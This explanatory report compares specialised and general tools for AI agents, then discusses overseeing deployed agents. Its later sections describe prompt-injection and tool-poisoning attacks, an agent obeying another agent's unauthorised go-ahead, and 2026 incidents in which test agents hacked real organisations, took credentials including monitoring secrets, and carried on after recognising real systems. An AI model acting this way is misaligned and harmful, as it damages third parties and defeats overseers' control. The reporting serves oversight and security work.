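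Replacing a specialised tool with a general one takes more than programming skill. A wrapper often includes credentials, such as a key that gives a travel company access to the railway's wholesale fares, and a model can't see those fares without the key, however well it programs. The wrapper also has a network connection to the service, which an agent in a sealed environment lacks. And its author has read the documentation, so the agent doesn't have to work out which code the railway uses for Vienna.

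OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter met these conditions for some jobs. Users supplied the data by uploading a file, Python needed no password, and GPT-4 had learned the common Python libraries in training. One tool could therefore draw charts, convert files between formats and solve equations, jobs that might otherwise have needed three separate tools. But it had no internet access, so it couldn't look up a fare or book a table.

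### Actions written as code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), which introduced the CodeAct method, tested whether models do better when they write their actions as Python instead of structured tool calls. The researchers gave 17 models the same functions in three formats: Python, structured JSON and plain text. On 82 tasks that typically needed several calls, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4 percent of the time with Python, 52.4 percent with JSON and 53.7 percent with text. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and more than 7.5 with the other two formats. Twelve of the 17 models succeeded more often with Python.

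Suppose a customer wants the cheapest day in January to travel from Vienna to Zurich, and the fare tool returns a plain number. The model could write:

```python
fares = {}
for day in range(1, 32):
    date = f"2027-01-{day:02d}"
    fares[date] = find_train_fare("Vienna", "Zurich", date)
cheapest = min(fares, key=fares.get)
print(cheapest, fares[cheapest])
```

The program makes 31 calls, compares the prices and returns one line. A model can also write 31 structured calls in a single response, which saves turns, but then all 31 results go into the context and the model has to find the lowest price itself.

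The program still calls `find_train_fare`, though. CodeAct changed how models used specialised functions but kept the functions, so its results are better evidence that code can combine tools than that it can replace them.

### From a special editor to a bare command line

Programming is a more direct test, because a command line can do almost anything that a coding tool can. SWE-agent (2024), a system from Princeton University, gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for a language model. One command showed a file 100 lines at a time, another changed chosen lines and rejected any edit that broke the syntax, and others searched the project and returned a short list of matches. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source Python projects, and then changed one part at a time:

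| Version | Problems solved, percent |
|---|---|
| Full set of commands | 18.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Editing without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| No editing command | 10.3 |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo solved 21 more problems with the special commands than with the ordinary command line. But a poorly designed tool could be worse than none. With a search tool that showed one match at a time, the model tended to page through every result, and it solved 11 fewer problems than with no search commands.

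The same group later released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is a command line. SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking, named after a common command-line program, to compare models without the influence of elaborate harnesses. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that people have checked. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0 percent on it with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's September 2026 results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 96 percent.

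These scores exaggerate what a command line can do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on the test increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, and a model that remembers a fix has little need for an editing tool. The scores also lack a comparison with the same models using a richer set of tools.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes such a comparison, though of whole harnesses and not just their tools. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the results with those from its own plainer harnesses. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat a ReAct loop in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat the METR harness it was compared with in only 14.5 percent. On PostTrainBench, by contrast, one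 model scored far higher with Codex than with OpenCode. Both of those harnesses offer a command line, so the number of tools probably doesn't explain the difference.

Steinberger writes in *Shipping at Inference-Speed* that he starts every project as a command-line program because agents "can call it directly and verify output". He finds that Codex can build and run iPhone apps without any MCP server. This is one experienced developer's account, and it concerns software tools with extensive public documentation.

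### Working the screen

Many programs have no command line for an agent to use. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of *computer use*, in which the harness sends the model a screenshot and the model replies with an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The harness then carries out the action and sends a new screenshot.

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks across nine applications, such as copying the "Revenue" column of a spreadsheet to a new sheet. Software checks the final state of the computer. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9 percent when computer use came out, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. The correction makes the two model scores only roughly comparable, but it can't account for a fivefold rise. The people tested were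 not experts in every application, so someone who uses a program daily would probably do better.

Screen control is most attractive for one-off jobs. Mowshowitz's *Claude Code #4* describes a user who had Claude cancel all his recurring Amazon orders through the browser. Another user pointed out that a browser extension could do this more efficiently and with a better interface, but that it was a joy not to have to choose and install one. Mowshowitz agreed, and said that for a frequent job he would use an extension or have Claude Code write one.

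### What a long list of tools costs

Suppose the travel company connects its assistant to ten MCP servers with 20 tools each, and each tool's definition takes up 300 tokens of context. The definitions fill 60,000 tokens before the customer types anything. If the customer's request needs three of the tools, only 900 of those tokens are useful. Since the harness resends the definitions on every pass, the model processes 720,000 tokens of them in a job with 12 passes.

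One remedy is to load only a search tool at first, then add the definitions of the tools it finds. If the search tool takes 500 tokens and finds the right three tools, the total is 1,400 tokens per pass, or at most 16,800 over the whole job. A command line needs only one short definition, but the model may then use tokens to read documentation.

The costs differ less than these token totals do, because AI companies charge less for *cached* text, which they have processed recently. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 720,000 tokens cost as much as 126,000 new ones. A forum post, *Why “90% fewer tokens” did not mean 90% lower coding-agent cost*, analysed 140 Codex runs in which cached input made up 96 percent of the tokens but 64 percent of the estimated cost. Shortening one part of the prompt may therefore barely change the bill. But caching doesn't free space in the context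 window or make it easier for the model to pick the right tool.

Anthropic published results for tool search in November 2025. In its example, more than 50 MCP tools took up about 77,000 tokens of context before any work began, and tool search cut this to about 8,700. On Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained less because it was already more accurate with the full list.

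Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, found a similar effect when they added 158 MCP tools to OSWorld. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally received only the tools for the application it was using. When the researchers gave it all 158, its success rate fell from 20.5 to 15.5 percent, and it used tools successfully on fewer of the tasks where they would have helped. The order of the list may matter too. Shuffling the alphabetical list raised the success rate to 22.7 percent, but almost all of the gain came on tasks where no tool offered a shortcut, so it may be partly chance.

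Tool results take up context, just as tool definitions do. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer database. With ordinary calls, the whole transcript enters the context as a result, and the model must then write it out again as an input. If the model instead writes a program that calls both tools, the transcript never enters the context. Anthropic also had the agent look up definitions only when it needed them, and estimated that the two changes together could cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, a 98.7 percent reduction. That figure describes one favourable example. When Anthropic measured a set of complex research tasks, calling tools through code reduced average token use by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297.

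### Where specialised tools do better

Jia and colleagues' main experiment tested what specialised tools add for a model that can already use the screen. At each step, the model could choose one of 11 basic operations, such as a click or a drag, or call an MCP tool. For example, installing an extension in the code editor VS Code took at least four steps on the screen and one with a tool. The table gives averages over three runs with a limit of 50 steps:

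| Model or system | Success, screen only | Success, with tools | Steps, screen only | Steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
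| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

Tools roughly doubled the success of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were poor at using the screen. They added only two or three points for Claude Sonnet 4 and for Agent-S2.5, a system in which o3 works with a second model that locates things on the screen. The substitution argument predicts this difference. Qwen2.5-VL is an exception, apparently because it was also bad at choosing and using tools.

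The tools' saving in steps held up better, at 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for Agent-S2.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones handle the screen much better, so tools may now improve accuracy even less. Tools should still save time, since each step on the screen requires a new screenshot and another run of the model.

The experiment favours the tools in one respect. Jia and colleagues made some of them by having o3 write programs to solve OSWorld's own tasks, then turning 72 successful programs into tools. Reviewers removed tools useful for only one task, but the rest probably suit the benchmark better than a typical MCP server would suit a typical office.

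Jia and colleagues also concluded that models make too little use of tools, because even Claude Sonnet 4 had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3 percent. Their measure is

rate = (nₜ + n_g) / (Nₜ + N_g)

Nₜ is the number of tasks where a tool would save effort, and nₜ is the number of those the model completed with a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks, and n_g is the number of those it completed without one. Failed tasks never count toward the rate, so it can't exceed the success rate, which was 43.3 percent. Claude made the choice the reviewers considered right in about 84 percent of the tasks it completed. The rate is low mostly because of failed tasks, and a model that completes more tasks will tend to have a higher rate for that reason alone.

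Long tasks remained hard with or without tools. On tasks that required four rounds of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 16.7 percent of the time with tools and 0 percent without them.

Specialised tools have two further advantages that a success rate doesn't measure. The first is narrow permissions. `find_train_fare` can't spend money, whatever the model writes, but a browser with access to the customer's railway account can buy a ticket, change a password or cancel an existing booking.

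The second is a readable record. Here is how the same purchase might appear in the logs of two agents:

```text
buy_ticket(from="Vienna", to="Zurich", date="2027-01-12", adults=2)

click(x=640, y=412)
```

The railway's accountant can check the first line without help. The second is the last of perhaps a dozen actions, and it can't be understood without the screenshot showing which button was at those coordinates. A program written by the agent is in between, since a programmer could read it but the accountant might not be able to.

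### Do skills and plugins help capable models?

A skill is also specialised, but it supplies a procedure instead of a function. A capable model may already know the procedure, just as it may be able to write the function.

SkillsBench (2026) compared agents with and without skills that people had written and checked. The skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where models have had a great deal of training. Skills the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average, which makes sense if a skill helps mainly by supplying something the model lacks.

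Skills drawn from an agent's experience can still help a little with software tasks. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) derived ten skills from an agent's attempts at 474 programming tasks. Eight described successful methods, and two described how to recover from trouble. The researchers then froze the skills and tested them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 362, 367 and 373 tasks in three runs without the skills, and 376, 377 and 378 with them, an average gain of about two percentage points. A different configuration solved 374, 380 and 387 tasks without the skills, so changing the configuration helped at least as much as adding them.

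The best-known set of skills for coding agents is Superpowers, a free plugin that the programmer Jesse Vincent released in October 2025. It instructs the agent to discuss the idea, write a specification and a plan, write tests before code, hand parts of the work to subagents, and have the result reviewed. Teaching slides from UT Austin illustrate the purpose of these steps with the request "Add retries to client.py". The request leaves open questions such as which failures are worth retrying and which operations are safe to repeat, and an agent that starts coding at once will settle them by accident.

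Superpowers had about 298,000 GitHub stars by October 2026, but stars measure only interest. Ganglani (2026), in *Superpowers Agentic Skills Framework*, notes that the figures for Superpowers' speed and quality come mostly from the people who built it. He also claims that an agent can't avoid the steps a skill prescribes, but a model can ignore them.

According to *Superpowers 6* (2026), a post on the release of version 6, a testing mistake at first made the new version seem no better on Codex. The plugin's developers had not properly separated the test environment from the computer it ran on, so every run had used the old version, 5.1.0. Once they fixed this, the improvements appeared on Codex too. The largest came from three changes, two of which removed work that the plugin itself had created: merging two review agents into one, preparing the reviewers' material in advance, and giving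 better advice on which kind of agent to use for each task.

A skill's effect on token use also depends on the size of the job. *Do Codex skills save tokens?*, written by the developer of another skill package, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with no skill, with a full skill and with a shortened one. On a small fix, the full skill used 7 percent more tokens than no skill, and the short one used 3 percent more. On a larger build, the skill saved tokens. Each version ran only once per task, so chance could explain differences this small. The forum post on the 140 Codex runs also describes a plugin test with two runs per version, where repeated runs differed by much more than the average effect.

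### How to read a test of a skill

Results for skills also conflict because researchers compare different things, according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review that examines 35 studies in detail. One common method compares an agent's success rate on tasks where it opened a skill with its rate on tasks where it didn't. Suppose an agent opens a skill on 60 of 100 tasks, mostly easy ones, and solves 48 of them, then solves 16 of the other 40. The skill looks excellent because the agent solved 80 percent of the tasks with it and 40 percent without it. But if the same agent solves 51 of those 60 tasks with no skill installed, the skill has probably done harm. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park that found this pattern in real data.

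Comparing the same 60 tasks with and without the skill is better, but it can still mislead. If an agent opens a skill only when it gets stuck, it opens the skill in attempts that happened to go badly, and a fresh attempt at the same task would do better on average even if the skill were harmless. It is safer to compare results on all 100 tasks, first with the skill available and then without it. This also captures side effects, since a skill's name and description in the prompt can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens it.

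The choice of tasks also matters. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) derives ten requirements from each skill and has an agent attempt each requirement with and without the skill. This measures how much a skill helps when it is relevant. A team that leaves the skill installed all year needs to know its average effect on all of their work, including the many unrelated tasks.

Extra computation can also account for a gain. Zhang describes a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the advantage of adding learned material could disappear once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a shortened description of each page. Zhang doesn't treat the extra computation as a flaw in every such test. A company deciding whether to install a skill wants to know the effect of the whole package, including the tokens it uses, while one with a fixed budget needs to know whether giving the plain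 agent more time would be a better use of the money.

### Choosing between them

For many jobs, the choice depends on how often the job will recur. Suppose a specialised tool costs b to build and check, and each use costs g with the general tool and s with the specialised one. The specialised tool pays for itself after

b / (g − s)

uses. With invented figures of $44 to build it, $0.60 for each job in the browser and $0.05 for each job with the tool, that is 80 uses. If the browser agent also fails one time in ten and each failure costs a clerk $5 of work, g rises to $1.10 and the tool pays for itself after 42.

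Better models lower g because they need fewer steps and fail less often. They also lower b because they can write the specialised tool themselves, as o3 did for OSWorld-MCP. Better models could therefore lead to fewer specialised tools or more, depending on whether g or b falls faster.

The formula doesn't account for errors that money can't easily fix. A general tool suits a job whose result is easy to check and undo, such as converting a file or fixing code that has good tests. For payments, medical records or deleting data, a specialised tool with narrow permissions and a readable log is worth having even if the agent will use it only a few times. A general tool may also lack the credentials it needs, since some services release data only through an approved connection.

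An agent can also have both general and specialised tools. The travel company could keep `find_train_fare` and `buy_ticket` as specialised tools and let the model write code to compare a month of fares. When a customer asks about a ferry company that has no API, the model could use a browser without access to anyone's account.

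## What tools mean for overseeing deployed agents

Suppose the travel company's assistant now has a fare tool, a purchase tool and a browser. The company needs some assurance that the assistant won't spend a customer's money by mistake, and so do the railway, the customer's bank and the bank's regulator. In 2023 critics of ChatGPT plugins questioned whether anyone should connect a model to outside services at all. By 2026 such connections were routine, and overseers had more specific questions about what an agent can reach, whose instructions it follows, who approves its actions, and who finds out when something goes wrong.

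### What the agent can reach

Stein calls the set of things an agent can do its *action space*. If an agent has only specialised tools, the list of tools describes the action space well.

A list of an agent's tools is much less informative if it includes a general-purpose tool. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code if it has an access key. An administrator who removes the Drive tool blocks only the first route. In Stein's download data, 95 percent of general-purpose tool downloads were of tools that can also change things.

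The more a browser or command line replaces specialised tools, the more the limits have to apply to the accounts, files and networks that the agent touches. For the travel company, they might look like this:

| Limit on | Setting | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A separate railway login that can buy tickets but not cancel them | Cancelling a customer's existing booking |
| Money | A payment card with a limit of €300 | Buying 40 tickets instead of 4 |
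| Files | Access to the timetable folder only | Sending customer records to a stranger |
| Network | Connections to the railway and the currency service only | Following a link to an unknown website |

Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they still apply if the model misunderstands a request or writes a new tool for itself. But they make the agent less useful, since an assistant with this network setting can't check a ferry company's prices. In some of its security tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead gave agents open internet access so that they could download what they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* says that this risk was acceptable with earlier models, but that the institute did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

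Stating a limit in the prompt does not enforce it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem.

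### Whose instructions it follows

An agent's context window holds the user's request, web pages, emails and tool results, all as tokens. Training teaches a model to obey the user and treat the rest as information, but no hard boundary separates the two, and a sentence in an email can look just like an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks an inbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

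Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions like these. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

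A 0.5 percent success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, successes kept coming at a steady rate. But contestants could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker usually has to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

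The rates for newer Claude models depend heavily on the type of tool and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for the two later models:

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding with restricted tools | 200 | 0% |
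| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | n/a | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but gave way in most of the screen-control tests, so a single attack success rate for the model would be misleading. If each screen-control attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86 percent of the time. Even with 200 attempts, the rate reached only 78.6 percent, which suggests that some situations are easy to exploit while attacks almost always fail in others.

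Safeguards outside the model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent.

Opus 5 has the best browser result so far, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but that is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Even that limit holds only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test, and attackers will design new ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

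Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Anthropic promotes its models' safety, Gray Swan sells security, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to write the paper about Gray Swan's contest. Even so, customers learn more from flattering figures than from none. They can't use the developers' safety documents to choose between models, though, because each developer reports something different. VentureBeat compared the documents of four developers. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of tool and showed what happens with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, for known attacks on one kind of tool. Meta pointed to a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no injection results.

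Plugins supply instructions by design, and the model has good reason to follow them, but the user may never have read them and the plugin's author can change them later. In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark had begun sending its author a copy of every email, after a series of harmless versions. The agents using it had called the email tool correctly, so even a model immune to prompt injection could not have prevented the copying.

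*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 public MCP servers. It found general security flaws in 7.2 percent and signs of *tool poisoning* (hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5 percent. The exact percentages call for some caution, because a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attack would work, and many of the other surveys come from companies that sell scanners. An administrator can reduce the risk by approving plugins one at a time and locking each to the approved version, so that an update needs a new review.

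Agents can also take instructions from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because an outside company's systems were not part of its task. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Some agents that read the same messages refused to take part. OpenAI says it is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

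### Approving each step, or watching

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* looked at how often users turn this off. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 or more. Experienced users also stopped Claude partway more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions.

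A likely explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that these users may also be giving Claude more ambitious tasks, and that Claude Code improved during the period. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, so someone who stopped Claude over a badly named variable but missed a deleted database would still count as attentive.

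Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article that is sceptical of step-by-step approval. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of requests if five in a thousand were harmful. But someone who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times in a row is likely to read the next request less carefully. A single request can also be hard to judge. Whether an agent should delete a folder may depend on 20 earlier steps that the reviewer hasn't read.

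Someone who monitors the whole run has that background, and software can do much of the monitoring. The disadvantage is that the agent can keep acting until someone intervenes. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time. This delay is tolerable when the agent is editing a copy of a program that the team can restore, but not when it is sending payments.

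It makes sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and anything the agent publishes, and to rely on monitoring for the rest. People are also more likely to read approval requests when there are fewer of them. Another model can review actions before they run, which is faster than human review and less prone to lapses from boredom. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already understood.

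### Four incidents in 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took unauthorised action against real organisations. All four cases arose in internal testing, with fewer safeguards than customers get, so they say little about how often deployed agents misbehave. OpenAI estimates that its production version of ChatGPT is over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on the same test. The incidents are more useful as a test of the overseers, who were among the best-informed in the world:

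| Incident | Unauthorised action began | Operator recognised it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's agents at three organisations | April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
| OpenAI's agent at an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| AISI's agents on the open internet | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |

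OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems used by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says its products and customer data were not affected.

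In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI had a monitor and people with the power to stop the run, but those people did not recognise how serious the activity was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

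OpenAI has since further isolated its test environments and set clearer rules on who can stop a run. It also requires that software monitor a model's written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, both independent groups, published their own review. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the missed warnings in May and June.

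Part of the cause was earlier training. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing their environment and cheating, which may have made such behaviour more likely later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one precaution against rewarding cheating. Reflection told an agent to try to earn full marks with wrong or incomplete solutions, then removed every training task on which it succeeded.

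OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Six had reached real organisations, three in total. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, its code ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company whose credentials it then took. The third case involved a company's web application.

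Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting the review, although the earliest had been on record since April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and said it would monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the prompt had told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated. This fairly describes how the runs began, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly identified the system as real in all four of its runs and carried on. The newest of the three models also identified the system as real and then stopped, but one case is not enough to show that newer models are safer.

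An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It read program files, settings and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, 83 days after it happened, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency first read the email almost 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

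OpenAI told the government that it had spent the weeks before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). His government set up a taskforce and a review of AI-related security incidents.

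AISI tested seven models on a security exercise. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them part of one connected line of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

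AISI's response was the fastest of the four. It stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, although the activity had already lasted three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself. It is now adding one that can block actions as they happen, narrowing internet access, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed.

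### Reading the records

Tools can also make a model's behaviour easier to inspect, because tool calls pass through the harness, which can record or block them. From those records, an overseer can count every purchase an agent made last month. When a chatbot gives bad advice, by contrast, its developer usually can't tell what the reader did with it.

The 2026 incidents partly support this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic could establish what their agents had done months earlier because the runs were recorded. OpenAI searched billions of them. But most of those records had gone unread, in Anthropic's case from April to July, so they hadn't alerted anyone to the breaches. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users have the same problem on a smaller scale, because tool histories are too long and complicated for most people to check.

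The argument holds best for specialised tools when software checks each call as it arrives, because clicks and commands are harder to interpret than named operations. For an agent with a command line, a complete log is mainly useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

Overseers can use a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted, which they can't learn from a log of its actions. Two agents might send the same request to the same server, one believing the server is part of an exercise and the other knowing it belongs to a real company. Anthropic could distinguish these cases only by reading what the models had written before acting. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the company was not monitoring the reasoning of agents in those evaluations at the time.

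A model's reasoning is imperfect evidence, though, because the model can be sincerely wrong. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, so a monitor that looked only for bad intentions could have missed the danger. AISI read its agents' records and still could not tell when the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. Outsiders are further disadvantaged because the leading developers usually don't show customers the raw reasoning.

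AISI's first warning came when its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Network traffic, bank statements and a railway's booking records don't depend on the agent's account of itself or on the harness working properly. The travel company can compare its agent's log of purchases with the card statement, and any difference is worth investigating.

### Who has to answer

When an agent causes trouble on someone else's system, the victim first has to find out whose agent it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. If the travel company's assistant reserved 40 seats by mistake, an identifier would let the railway contact the company instead of just blocking an unknown visitor.

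Identifiers would help less with the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face might have traced the attack sooner if the traffic had carried OpenAI's name, but an agent that has bypassed its controls may not be using the connection that adds the identifier, and criminals would leave it out. Identifiers would help most in ordinary cases, where the operator isn't trying to hide and the victim needs to know whom to contact.

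Public records of AI incidents let others learn from them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) summarises the breaches and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The monitor can list only incidents that someone has already disclosed, so other governments could not have learned about the Medicare breach from it during the summer.

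Regulators can also monitor the tools agents use, and the UK's financial authorities have tried this with the method from Stein's census. Stein suggests that regulators also track which tools banks and other critical organisations rely on. Many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect many agents at once. The harm would depend on what the agents' tools let them do.

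As of December 2026, laws mostly address computer intrusion in general or the companies that develop AI, and less often agents themselves. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, and the government's taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence in connection with OpenAI's agent. Such laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are difficult to apply when no person chose the target. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the taskforce would also consider whether existing law is suitable for AI. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

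The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach like the one at Medicare would probably fall outside it. Both laws direct the report to a public authority, and neither requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent has entered.
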